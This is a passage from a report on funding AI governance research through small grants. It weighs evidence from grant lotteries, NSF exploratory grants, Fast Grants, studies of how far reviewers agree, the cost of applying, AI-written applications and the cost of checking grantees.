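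The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which fund unconventional health research. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 researchers who had passed the quality check, for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers (95 per cent interval 0.67 to 1.39), and the ratio for citations was 1.06 (0.79 to 1.43). The publication results are consistent with anything from a fall of a third to a rise of nearly 40 per cent. They don't contradict the Marsden result, because the intervals for both publications and citations include a modest benefit.

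The methods of these studies apply to AI governance research better than their findings do. Most applicants to these funds had research jobs, so rejected applicants kept working and publishing, which narrowed the gap between them and the grantees. Someone who needs a grant to pay the rent may not do the work at all without it, so the effect could be much larger. Papers and citations are also poor measures of policy work, since officials who act on a brief seldom cite it in a journal.

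The small number of grants is a bigger obstacle. Stafford, Rombach and Hind (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, warn that randomised trials of funding are often less practical and more expensive than they first appear, largely because they need so many participants. The Long-Term Future Fund made about six microgrants for specific governance research projects in 16 months. At that rate, funding 44 people would have taken almost ten years, and that is half the number in a New Zealand study that was itself too small. Of the AI funders covered so far, only BlueDot makes enough small grants to run a useful lottery, and it would probably have to combine governance with other subjects.

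### The National Science Foundation's small grants

The best-documented scheme of small grants without outside review is Small Grants for Exploratory Research, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran from 1990 to 2006. Programme officers, who are NSF's own specialists, could award up to $200,000 for up to two years based on a few pages and their own judgement. This in effect gave them the same freedom that Manifund gives its regrantors. NSF later raised the limit to $400,000, but most grants were much smaller. It made 4,972 awards worth $284 million, an average of a little under $60,000.

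NSF hired the research company SRI International to evaluate the scheme. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) describes how their team interviewed 20 programme managers, analysed publications and patents, and in 2008 surveyed more than 4,000 grantees, of whom 80 per cent replied. That response rate is high for a survey covering grants up to 18 years old, and slightly higher than Scott Alexander got from his own grantees after one to three years.

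Two-thirds of respondents had used their first small grant as the basis for a full grant proposal, or planned to. About 17 per cent of these had not yet submitted one. Of those who had, 73 per cent had won a full grant and 9 per cent were still waiting. This means that about 40 per cent of all respondents had gone from a small grant to a full one. Reviewers normally accepted fewer than one proposal in four, so the small-grant holders succeeded about three times as often as ordinary applicants.

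This evidence for the small grants is weaker than it sounds, for the reason described above. The officers had picked these people because they thought well of them, and researchers whose first experiments failed had less reason to apply. Wagner and Alexander acknowledge the problem. They had no control group and considered both a randomised trial and its usual substitutes invalid in this case.

They claim that more than 10 per cent of the awards led to "transformative" results, such as a new field of research. They had expected about 1 per cent to be spectacular, and the US National Academies had suggested 3 per cent as a reasonable hope for risky research. One small grant in the 1990s paid for early work on reading DNA by passing it through a tiny pore, before anyone had proposed the method in a refereed journal. Another started research on how genes affect honeybee behaviour.

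The 10 per cent figure deserves some caution. The team found candidates through grantees' survey answers and officers' comments, and both groups had reason to think highly of their projects. Analysts then checked the examples against citations and other documents, but the article doesn't explain how they used these examples to calculate a percentage for nearly 5,000 grants. Wagner and Alexander accepted the figure and concluded from so many successes that the officers had been too cautious.

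The officers used the scheme sparingly. NSF let them spend up to 5 per cent of its funds this way, but a 2001 review found that they spent about 0.6 per cent. Wagner and Alexander suspect that NSF did not reward staff for taking risks. Manifund hopes that letting people decide alone will make them bolder, but this was not enough at NSF, and an officer who alone backs a strange idea that fails has nobody to share the blame with.

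The most useful lesson for policy research is the value of conversation between officers and researchers. Most awards followed such a discussion, and Wagner and Alexander found that this produced many of the best projects. Researchers often did not realise how important their own idea might be. Joel Becker's advice to Robert Long before the $7,200 grant on AI consciousness worked in much the same way. The programme's officers accepted 76 per cent of proposals in 2005 because they had already discouraged the weak ones, so a low acceptance rate is not in itself a sign of quality.

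In the project closest to social science, two young psychologists wanted to use virtual reality to study how people respond to threats. The small grant let them test a method from another field, and NSF gave them at least three more grants for the work. A governance researcher might similarly borrow methods from aviation safety to study AI accidents. But a test of a method gives a fairly clear answer within months, while it may take years to tell whether an argument about AI liability is useful.

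### Fast Grants

In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set up Fast Grants to pay for COVID-19 research. They launched it about ten days after having the idea. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, the programme offered scientists at academic institutions $10,000 to $500,000, with a decision within 48 hours. It funded only work that could help with the pandemic within six months, and grantees had to post their results publicly before peer review. Otherwise they could spend the money as they liked.

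The founders of Fast Grants expected a few hundred applications at most. According to RealKM (2021), they received 4,000 serious ones within a week. During 2020 they raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants, or about $190,000 per grant. At the time of the count, more than 356 papers had credited Fast Grants with funding, but the scientists might have done the same studies with money from elsewhere.

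Collison, Cowen and Hsu asked Fast Grants recipients how the grants had affected their work. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 64 per cent said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32 per cent said the grant had sped it up by a few months. The founders had mainly hoped to speed up research, so they were surprised by how many recipients said their work would not have happened otherwise.

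Few funders ask so directly about additionality, and the answers are encouraging. But grateful recipients may overstate a grant's importance, and most people are bad at guessing what they would have done without it. Recipients who didn't reply may also differ from those who did. Only 81 of the 260 recipients answered another question in the survey. If the same 81 people answered this one, about 52 said the work depended on the grant. The share among all recipients could then be anywhere from 20 per cent, if all the non-respondents would have gone ahead anyway, to 89 per cent, if none of them would have. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but the survey data can't narrow it further.

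Researchers at Yale developed SalivaDirect, a very successful saliva test for COVID-19, with help from a Fast Grant. They had not been able to get timely funding from Yale's own school of public health, even though the university has an endowment of more than $30 billion. This case is good evidence of additionality, and more convincing than the percentages, because an obvious alternative funder had the chance to pay in time and did not. A funder of AI governance research could collect similar evidence by asking applicants where else they had sought funding.

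Fast Grants could decide in 48 hours partly because it only considered applicants who led a research group and were already working on COVID-19. Reviewers could look up their record and trust that a laboratory was ready. A reviewer who has two days to judge an unknown civil servant's plan for a paper on AI audits has much less information. Speed was also unusually important for Fast Grants because thousands of people were dying every day, so a few months' delay mattered enormously. In governance, speed matters about as much when a public consultation closes in six weeks, but many projects have no such deadline.

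### The British Academy's lottery

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, runs the scheme most like a microgrant programme for governance research. Its Small Research Grants are worth £500 to £10,000 and last up to two years. Some already fund work on AI governance. In the 2025–26 awards, Giota Alevizou of King's College London received £9,951 to study how public institutions such as the BBC handle the obligations that come with AI, and Christian Arnold of the University of Birmingham received £10,000 to test whether conversations with AI models shift people's political views.

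Since 2022 the academy has chosen these grants by partial lottery. Its Fellows, who are senior scholars, first judge whether each proposal is good enough to fund, based on the quality of the idea, the applicant's record, the method, the timetable and the budget. Every proposal that passes goes into a random draw. Ken Emond, the academy's head of research awards, told a webinar that nobody picks favourites before the draw (Schulz, 2024, *Grants go random to beat bias*). He said that under the old system, a lot of time at the end went into making "very fine distinctions" between good applications.

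The British Academy extended its partial randomisation trial to 2028 after the first three years. The table combines figures from the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), its latest list of awards, and Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), which covers the first four rounds.

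| Measure | Before the lottery | Since the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per round | About 600 | Over 1,200 in the latest round |
| Share of applications from non-white researchers | 25% | 35% |
| Share of awards to non-white researchers | 19% | 34% |
| Share of applications from Asian or Asian British researchers | 13% | 19% |
| Share of awards to Asian or Asian British researchers | 11% | 17% |
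| Share of awards to independent scholars or people outside Oxford, Cambridge and London | 85% | 87% |

The figures for non-white researchers suggest that awards changed both because different people applied and because the draw treated applicants more equally. Before the lottery, a white applicant was about 1.4 times as likely to win as a non-white one, and since then their chances have been almost equal. If the old gap had persisted, non-white researchers would have won about 27 per cent of the awards once they submitted 35 per cent of the applications. So a little over half of the rise in their share of awards came from the change in who applied.

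The evidence that the draw itself made selection fairer is weaker. Asian and Asian British researchers received a slightly smaller share of awards than of applications both before and after the change. Before the trial, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke analysed earlier rounds and concluded that random allocation would have made no difference to awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or geography, according to Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky-dip for research funding*. The academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, told Times Higher Education that he had not expected the lottery to change who applied.

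Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, tested the lottery's effect on applications more carefully. To separate it from general trends, they compared the scheme's applicants with those for two of the academy's fellowships, which had no lottery. They attribute about 500 additional applicants a year to the lottery. Numbers rose in every group they examined, with the largest rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Emond runs the scheme, so the study is not fully independent, but the method is sound.

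More applications have made the grants harder to win. In July 2024 Emond said the British Academy was funding 27 per cent of about 900 applications a round, or about 243. In the 2025–26 round, the academy made 244 awards worth over £2.2 million, but the success rate had fallen to 19 per cent. If about 60 per cent of applicants passed the quality check, as in earlier rounds, each had about a one in three chance in the draw. The academy has since made unsuccessful applicants wait at least one full round before resubmitting the same proposal.

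The lottery is not quick either. According to the British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027*, applications closed on 4 November 2026 and applicants will hear by 16 April 2027, more than 23 weeks later. The draw takes almost no time, but Fellows must first assess every proposal. A funder who wants fast grants would need a much lighter quality check as well as a lottery.

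The academy has not yet published evidence on whether the winners do better research than they would have without the money. Clarke and Barnett are collecting it by following the careers of winners and losers. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grants Frequently Asked Questions* calls this the largest experiment of its kind. The first six rounds probably put more than 3,000 applications into the draw. If the data are as variable as New Zealand's, a sample that large would reduce the uncertainty about publications from about 40 per cent either way to about 6 per cent. The real result will be less precise, because some losers will apply again and win and some people will decline to take part, but it should still be the best evidence available on the effects of a £10,000 grant.

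AI governance funders will have to interpret that result carefully, because the academy's grants can't pay for the applicant's own time. They cover costs such as travel, data, interpreters and research assistants. PhD students can't apply. Independent scholars can, and more than 40 were among the scheme's award holders by early 2025. The academy acts as their research office and pays them directly, but they also need another source of income. The trial will therefore mostly measure the effect of £10,000 in expenses on people who already have an income. The effect could be larger or smaller for someone who would use the money to take two months off work.

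The lottery's effect on applications probably carries over better to AI safety funding. People who had assumed they would be rejected seem more willing to apply when a funder says openly that it will choose among good proposals at random. AI safety funders often fund people they already know, so many potential applicants may expect rejection.

### How far reviewers agree

The case for a lottery depends partly on how well reviewers can tell good proposals apart. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 cancer research applications, with several reviewers for each. The reviewers agreed no more than chance would produce. On average, two scores for the same application were about as far apart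 as two scores for different applications.

That result applies only to strong proposals, because the institutes had eventually funded all 25 of the real applications. The reviewers might well have agreed about weak proposals.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82 per cent of the weaker applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. More expert reviewers did no better than less expert ones. A partial lottery suits this pattern because reviewers remove the weak proposals, which they can do fairly reliably, and chance decides among the rest.

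Other studies measure reviewer agreement on a scale from about 0, when reviewers' scores are unrelated, to 1, when reviewers agree perfectly about which applications are better. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine NSF programmes and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund. At 0.18, less than a fifth of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the applications.

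Reviewers seem to agree much more at some funders. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European Union research fellowships and training grants, reports very high agreement between reviewers, even before they had discussed the proposals. The figures are not directly comparable, because that study used a different review process and different statistics, but they are a reason to doubt that reviewers' scores are noise at every funder.

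Choosing reviewers differently may not reduce disagreement much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether agreement was related to reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, or to the kind of application. Several of these factors were related to agreement, but most of the effects were small. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed less, for example, but that would be a poor reason to appoint them.

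None of these studies measured how much reviewers agree about AI governance proposals. Agreement could easily be lower than in medicine, because a lawyer and an economist may disagree about what counts as good evidence, and people who fear very advanced AI want different research from those who worry about biased software. If so, a second or third reviewer for a $3,000 grant would add little except the chance to catch an obvious mistake. But disagreement can also be informative, because a hits-based funder may be looking for projects that one expert loves and another dislikes. Averaging the two scores would hide that disagreement.

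### Whether larger grants buy proportionally more

A funder with $100,000 can make 20 grants of $5,000 or five of $20,000. The choice should depend on how quickly returns fall as grants get larger. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) studied university researchers in three disciplines with grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. They measured each researcher's work over four years by the number of papers, the total citations to them, the citations to the most cited paper and the number of highly cited papers.

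Researchers with more money had only slightly more impact, and each additional dollar generally went with a smaller gain than the last. Those who also had grants from a second federal agency were no more productive than those who did not. Funders usually try to give more to stronger researchers, which should have made large grants look more effective in this comparison than they were. The weak relationship between funding and impact is therefore quite strong evidence against concentrating money on a few people, at least in those fields.

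Suppose that a grant's impact rises with the square root of its size. A $5,000 grant then achieves half as much as a $20,000 grant, so four $5,000 grants achieve twice as much as one $20,000 grant for the same money. The square root is only an illustration, but smaller grants achieve more per dollar whenever each additional dollar, starting from the first, adds less impact than the one before.

Returns on a grant for a governance project probably rise sharply at the point where the project becomes possible and flatten only after that. If a survey costs $8,000, a grant of $5,000 may produce nothing unless the researcher can find the rest. The Canadian researchers already had salaries and laboratories, so they were mostly past that point. Their results are a good argument against giving a well-funded institute another $500,000, but they are little help in judging whether $2,000 is enough for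 an independent researcher.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of funding systems, sets out the opposing argument that equal shares would waste money on less productive people. According to this argument, a few researchers produce a large share of all important work, and past performance predicts future performance fairly well. Some science also needs telescopes, supercomputers or large groups. Governance research does not need telescopes, but the argument about productivity applies to it too. That argument is less useful to a funder of newcomers, who have no past performance to judge.

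The size and length of a grant may also affect what researchers try to do with it. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered hypothetical grants of random size and duration to a nationally representative sample of American academics and asked how each grant would change their plans. Longer grants made respondents more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer grants and larger grants both made respondents less concerned with speed. Respondents would tend to use small grants to start new projects and large ones to expand existing work.

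Respondents were describing what they would do, and people may behave differently with real money. Still, the finding about tenure is discouraging for funders who hope that microgrants will fund bold work by outsiders. A recent graduate with three months of money has to think about the next job, and a safe, publishable paper helps more in getting one than an ambitious project that fails. A funder that wants risky governance research from such people may have to offer longer support, or promise that an honest failure will not count against them in later applications. Small grants seem better suited to starting new projects and finding out whether they deserve more funding.

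### Winning once and winning again

A successful first experiment usually leads to a larger grant, which many funders treat as proof that they chose well. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) tested whether later grants are good evidence of this. It used the review scores and funding decisions for recent PhD graduates who applied to a large Dutch programme, and compared those just above the funding line with those just below it, whose scores were almost the same.

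Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. The researchers found no evidence that better work explained the gap. Later reviewers seem to have treated the first grant as a mark of quality. Part of the gap also arose because the losers applied for other grants less often.

A first grant can greatly help someone's career without improving their research. If the same happens in AI safety, a valuation based on later funding, such as Manifund's of Timaeus, would partly measure the advantage of having won before. The 73 per cent success rate of NSF's small-grant holders has the same problem. This matters to donors because the later money might otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

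The Dutch grants were much larger and more prestigious than a microgrant, so a $3,000 award presumably influences later funders less. It might still have some effect in a small field, where the same few grant-makers read many of the applications and know who has backed whom. Independent researchers also have fewer other credentials, so a small award from a respected funder may stand out more on their CV than on a professor's.

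The finding about unsuccessful applicants is easier to act on. Someone who narrowly misses a microgrant may give up on governance research, particularly if they have no university post to return to. The British Academy tells people who lose in its draw that their proposal was good enough to fund but the budget ran out. Shah says that early-career researchers find this easier to report to their departments than an ordinary rejection. An AI governance funder could tell applicants who narrowly miss out the same thing, whether or not it uses a lottery.

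## What it costs to apply, to select and to check

Most applicants for small grants are turned down, so unsuccessful applicants do most of the unpaid work of writing proposals. Funders don't include the time this takes in their accounts, though it is easy to estimate roughly.

### Grant money per hour of applying

Suppose a programme receives *N* applications that take *h* hours each, and makes *k* awards of size *a*. The applicants spend *N* × *h* hours between them and receive *k* × *a* in grants, so an hour of applying brings in, on average:

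*k* × *a* / (*N* × *h*)

The Pulitzer Center chose 13 projects from 160 applications for grants of up to $4,000. It hasn't published how long the applications took, but 10 hours each seems plausible, since applicants also need CVs, letters of recommendation and a plan for assessing results. If that estimate is right and every winner received the maximum, the applicants together spent 1,600 hours to win $52,000, or $32.50 for each hour of work.

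The winners still have to carry out their projects with the money, so this is not a wage. If we also assume that an hour of the applicants' time is worth $20, the time they spent was worth $32,000, or 62 cents for every dollar of grants.

Large grants cost much less to apply for in proportion to their size. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members at two British research councils. They put the cost of applying and reviewing at 13 per cent of the value of the grants, with applicants bearing 89 per cent of that cost. Only 11 per cent of the people surveyed replied, so the estimate is rough. The average British application was for about £849,000 and cost about £24,000 to prepare and review. To match the British applicants' costs in proportion to grant size, the Pulitzer Center's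 applicants would have had to finish their applications in under two hours.

A 15-minute form like BlueDot's could make this possible. BlueDot's grants average about $3,160, but it hasn't published an acceptance rate, so the table uses two assumed rates, 25 per cent and 6.4 per cent. The second is the rate in Astral Codex Ten's 2025 round.

| Application | Acceptance rate | Average grant | Hours per application | Grant money per hour |
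|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long form | 8.1% | $4,000 (assumed) | 10 (assumed) | $32.50 |
| 15-minute form | 25% (assumed) | $3,160 | 0.25 | $3,160 |
| 15-minute form, more competition | 6.4% (assumed) | $3,160 | 0.25 | $810 |
| 15-minute form after five hours of preparation | 6.4% (assumed) | $3,160 | 5.25 (assumed) | $39 |

In the last row, the short form is hardly better than the long one because applicants who expect fierce competition will first spend hours on the idea, the budget and the wording, even if typing the answers takes only 15 minutes.

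### Why a shorter form may not save time

In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) model a grant round as a contest in which researchers compete by spending time on proposals. Each researcher has an idea of some value and chooses how strong a proposal to write. Stronger proposals take longer, but a good idea is easier to write up well than a poor one. The funder can't see the value of the ideas, so it ranks the proposals. Researchers keep improving their proposals until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra work.

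In a simple example, 100 researchers compete for ten grants and reviewers rank the proposals perfectly. The ten people with the best ideas are sure to win only if their proposals are so strong that matching them isn't worth the eleventh person's time. If the eleventh project is worth $3,000, matching them must take $3,000 worth of that person's time. The top ten have better ideas, so they can reach the same standard with perhaps $2,500 worth of time. If their projects are worth $4,000 on average, each grant produces an average net gain of $1,500.

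Suppose the funder has money for only one grant. The best two ideas are probably almost equally valuable, say $5,000 and $4,900. The winner has to put nearly $4,900 worth of time into applying to beat the other, so the grant produces almost no net value.

In this model, less effort is wasted when reviewers make mistakes, as real reviewers do. Top applicants gain little from polishing a proposal further if reviewers can't see the difference, so they stop sooner. But the waste still grows as awards become scarce, and when a grant brings prestige or promotion, since people will spend time to win those as well. In that case, a programme with few awards can prevent more research than it funds. This could easily happen with microgrants for newcomers, who may value a respected funder's name on their CV more than the $3,000.

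Gross and Bergstrom chose the numbers in their examples without data, so the model shows the direction of these effects but not their size. They assume that researchers recover a third of the effort they put into a proposal, because writing it sharpens their ideas. That isn't unreasonable, since 80 per cent of the applicants who answered Pollitt and colleagues said that applying had helped their thinking at least somewhat.

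The model also predicts that a shorter form alone will save applicants little effort. Their effort depends on the grant's value to them and the number of awards, so if a funder halves the form, applicants will spend longer on the half that remains.

For *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (2013), Herbert, Barnett and colleagues surveyed people who had applied to Australia's main medical research funding scheme in 2012. An average proposal took 34 working days to prepare, and the 3,727 proposals together took about 550 working years. That time was worth about AU$66 million in salaries, or 14 per cent of the scheme's budget. Funding went to 731 proposals, so applicants spent about 173 working days for every grant awarded. Proposals were between 80 and 120 pages long, and nine of those pages contained the key scientific information.

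The funder then cut the form from about 100 pages to about 50. Barnett, Graves and colleagues repeated the survey in *The impact of a streamlined funding application process on application time* (2015) and found that the average application time had risen by four days, to 38. Competition was getting stronger, and some applicants lost time adapting old material to the new format. Even so, three-quarters of respondents preferred the new form, and some said they had spent more time on the science. Both surveys relied on volunteers' memories, so the size of the rise may not be exact, but they show no sign of the large saving in time the funder had hoped for.

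The extra work doesn't seem to have helped individual applicants. Herbert and colleagues found that those who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) found the same among American astronomers and psychologists, who spent an average of 171 hours on each proposal. But stopping early could still hurt an applicant's chances. People with weaker ideas may need longer to make them presentable, which would hide any benefit from the extra time.

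Applications took even less time in a much smaller Australian scheme, which offered health workers up to AU$80,000, limited proposals to 1,200 words and largely ignored applicants' track records. Barnett, Herbert and colleagues (2015) report in *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* that applicants spent an average of seven days on a proposal. That is a fifth of the time for the big scheme, but the money at stake was smaller by an even larger factor. Applicants to the small scheme won about AU$740 for each day they spent, against about AU$3,800 in the big one. Any project takes some minimum time to plan, and that time is large relative to a small grant.

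Reviewers for the small scheme sent every applicant written comments, and in 2013 about a third of the eligible proposals were improved versions of ones that had failed earlier. A microgrant funder could encourage similar resubmissions by sending two sentences of feedback to applicants who narrowly missed funding.

A short form saves the most time when applicants don't feel they are competing. BlueDot takes applications all year and judges each one against a standard, which should help as long as it accepts a reasonable share of them. A partial lottery has a similar effect, because extra polish doesn't help a proposal that is already good enough for the draw. In the model, the lottery's efficiency depends on how many proposals qualify and doesn't fall when there are fewer awards, though the average funded project is somewhat weaker. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased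 female representation* links a draw before peer review to lower estimated costs in a German scheme.

Lightspeed Grants, another fast funder, designed its application form to take one or two hours. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants apply by July 6th*, it invited people who might "spend a ton of unnecessary time on it" to fill it in on a group call.

### Too many applicants

Catalyst, a British organisation that was preparing to close, offered £3,000 grants in November 2025 through a programme called Kindling. The grants were for "tech justice", meaning work on injustice that technology causes or deepens. *What Kindling is teaching us about tech justice grant making* (Roberson, 2026) reports that the programme received 92 applications and funded ten. If each application took 10 hours, applicants as a group won about £33 per hour spent applying, close to the Pulitzer Center's figure.

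Many of the rejected proposals were for good community projects that used technology but did not address an injustice caused by it. Others were too big for £3,000, such as plans to build major new systems when the grant might have paid for a first investigation. Some applicants said the community would lead the work but gave no evidence of how. A funder could easily prevent the first two problems by publishing three examples of projects it would refuse and letting people send a two-line question before they start writing a proposal.

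In 2023 the European AI & Society Fund, which supports public interest work on AI, offered grants of €30,000, somewhat above the microgrant range. It planned to accept applications on a rolling basis and assess them on three dates, but it received 159 applications in less than two months. It spent the whole €200,000 budget on seven grants in the first round and had to close the programme (European AI & Society Fund, *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call*, 2023).

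The fund wanted to let organisations apply when a need arose. But few foundations in its field hold open calls, so organisations applied as soon as they could. The fund could have reserved a third of the money for each date, but that would have paid for only about two grants at a time. Rolling applications work only if the budget is large enough to last.

The fund had also promised decisions within a month, and its small team had no time to write individual feedback. The fund concluded that giving out €2 million would have taken about as much work as giving out €200,000 if the number of applications had been the same. Reviewers in the small Australian scheme spent 36 minutes on each proposal before they met. If two people had spent that long on each of the fund's 159 applications, they would have needed about 190 hours. At an assumed €40 an hour, this would have cost €7,600, which is nearly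 4 per cent of the fund's budget but only 0.4 per cent of €2 million.

Demand has kept growing. In 2025 the European AI & Society Fund received 325 proposals for 15 grants on holding AI users to account, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026). The fund now gives existing grantees €5,000 for training and wellbeing, and 29 asked for it in 2025. Small grants like these are easy to run because the fund already knows everyone who can apply, which also means they can't bring in anyone new.

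### Applications written by AI

Writing an application used to take enough time to put off people who weren't serious, but AI makes this much less of an obstacle. *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that Geraint Rees of University College London told a League of European Research Universities webinar that the extra cost of producing an application "falls to zero" when an AI agent can write and submit it.

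Rees and James Wilsdon, who runs the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), collected figures from 12 research funders. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose by 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025, with increases ranging from 14 per cent for British Academy postdoctoral fellowships to 142 per cent for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that only 5 per cent of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20 per cent in 2018. Rees and Wilsdon can't say how much of the rise in applications is due to AI, since shrinking budgets elsewhere could also lead people to apply more often. But the timing of the rise and its recent acceleration make AI a likely cause.

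Reducing the cost of each application doesn't necessarily reduce what applicants spend overall. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How AI can help you find and win more grants*, an employee of the non-profit Curious Learning said that AI had cut the organisation's cost per application by perhaps half, and that it now submitted twice as many. Its total cost is therefore about the same, while funders have twice as many of its applications to read, as the contest model predicts. The same person estimated that non-profits usually spend $5,000 to $10,000 on each application, in which case applying for a $4,000 grant would lose money even if the application succeeded.

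Short application forms are especially vulnerable to AI-written answers. Reviewers used to learn something from how clearly an applicant explained the problem in three paragraphs, but an AI model can now write three clear paragraphs about almost anything. IVAR's *AI and the future of funding applications* warns that such text no longer necessarily reflects what a person knows or can deliver. A study of American research proposals and awards, described in Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), also linked AI use to more generic ideas.

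Some applications seemed "auto-generated and unedited" to Kindling's reviewers. The reviewers understood why people under pressure took shortcuts, but found it harder to trust the work behind these applications.

The most detailed account is *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, by the manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund, a one-person fund for research on AI systems that accept correction from people. He received more than 100 applications in 2026. He counts obviously AI-written text against an applicant because it often means that the person lacks motivation or can't see how bad the text is. He accepts that some applicants may instead not be fluent in English, and regrets that this makes it harder to fund brilliant outsiders.

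He then used AI himself, having Anthropic's model Claude assess 93 of the applications against a draft of his criteria after he had made his own notes. This took about 13 hours, much of which he spent on other work. Claude's verdict on whether an applicant was promising differed from his in about a fifth of cases. Claude's assessments changed his mind about 13 per cent of the applications, mostly for the worse, but about 4 per cent got a second chance. He was not very impressed by the overall agreement, because most applications were weak and marking all of them "Not Promising" would have matched his judgments more often. The exercise still seems worthwhile, since it gave four applicants a second chance for a couple of days' work.

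According to DORA, an initiative to reform research assessment, most public funders explicitly forbid reviewers to put any part of an application into an AI system, because of confidentiality. The corrigibility fund avoids much of the confidentiality problem in its second round by treating all applications as public.

Other funders have tried to limit applicants' use of AI. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health made applications ineligible if AI had substantially developed them. Rees and Wilsdon consider such bans unenforceable, partly because detection tools wrongly flag much human writing as AI-generated. They would prefer funders to look more at researchers' track records and less at written proposals. That could work for professors, but it would shut out the newcomers whom many microgrants are meant to reach.

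A short call is a better test for newcomers. Someone who wants $3,000 to study AI procurement should be able to explain in ten minutes which officials they will interview and why. A funder with 30 finalists could call them all in a day. The corrigibility fund's manager made video calls only to the few finalists he was unsure about, which takes even less time.

Funders can also share applications. *Lightcone Commons*, which is taking over some of the Long-Term Future Fund's applicants, lets several donors read the same application. *We're building grantmaking ai public funding infrastructure* describes a similar site that has public profiles and is starting with $1 million for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. In the formula, sharing raises the money available per hour spent applying, so applicants have less reason to write a separate version of the same proposal for each funder.

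### What one check is worth

Reports take much less time in total than applications because only grantees write them. If the Pulitzer Center's three reports take a combined 15 hours per project, the 13 grantees will spend 195 hours on them, compared with 1,600 hours for applications.

A check that costs *c* pays for itself if *q* × *s* × *G* > *c*, where *G* is the size of the grant, *q* is the chance that the grant goes wrong in a way the check would reveal, and *s* is the share of the money the check would then save.

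This example assumes that one grant in 20 goes wrong and that a check would save half the money. It also assumes that the check takes two hours of staff time at $50 an hour and two hours of the grantee's time at $25 an hour, for a total of $150.

| Grant | Expected saving | Cost of the check | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $50 | $150 | $100 lost |
| $20,000 | $500 | $150 | $350 gained |

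On these assumptions, a check breaks even on a grant of $6,000. But if the funder has already paid the whole grant and could recover only a tenth of the money, the break-even point rises to $30,000, above the microgrant range. A funder that pays in advance should therefore do most of its checking before the payment, for example by confirming the applicant's identity and phoning a referee.

Some losses to fraud will remain. The corrigibility fund's manager expects many applicants to lie to him, and writes that "the right amount of falling prey to fraud is not zero". A funder that never loses $2,000 to a dishonest applicant is probably also turning away honest people who look unusual.

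### What a funder learns from hundreds of grants

A check that costs more than it saves on a $2,000 grant can still be worthwhile if it improves later grants. Suppose a funder makes 500 such grants a year, for a total of $1 million, and checks 100 of them at random for $15,000. It would expect to save only $5,000 directly. But suppose the checks also have a one in four chance of revealing that a fifth of its money, perhaps the part for conference travel, does only half as much good as the rest. Moving that $200,000 to better projects would be worth $100,000 a year, so the expected gain is $25,000 in the first year alone.

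A funder with 20 grants of $2,000 would gain much less. The same discovery would be worth $4,000 a year, or $1,000 after allowing for the one in four chance, while checking all 20 grants would cost $3,000. The funder would also find it hard to learn anything reliable from only four travel grants.

BlueDot's programme is large enough for this to work. By checking a random sample of 100 of its 1,362 Rapid Grants, BlueDot could estimate, to within about nine percentage points, what share of projects were finished. At $150 each, the checks would cost about a third of 1 per cent of the $4.3 million it has given out. If 2 per cent of grantees had misused the money, the checks would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

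However, BlueDot would learn little about AI governance research from an ordinary random sample. If one grant in 20 is for governance, a sample of 100 would include only about five. BlueDot would need to sample the governance grants separately or check all of them.

### Four ways to check

The costs below use the same hourly rates and are averages over all the grants in a programme. The assumptions are that a form takes the grantee half an hour and staff ten minutes, that a public page takes the grantee an hour and staff five minutes, and that a quarter of grantees apply again, which takes half an hour of staff time for each.

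| Method | Cost per grant (assumed) | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of one grant in five | $30 | Includes people who would not have reported | The funder learns nothing about the other four |
| Short form for everyone | $21 | Covers every kind of project | Grantees describe their own success, and some don't reply |
| Public project page | $29 | Outsiders can check the work at no cost to the funder | Some grantees need privacy |
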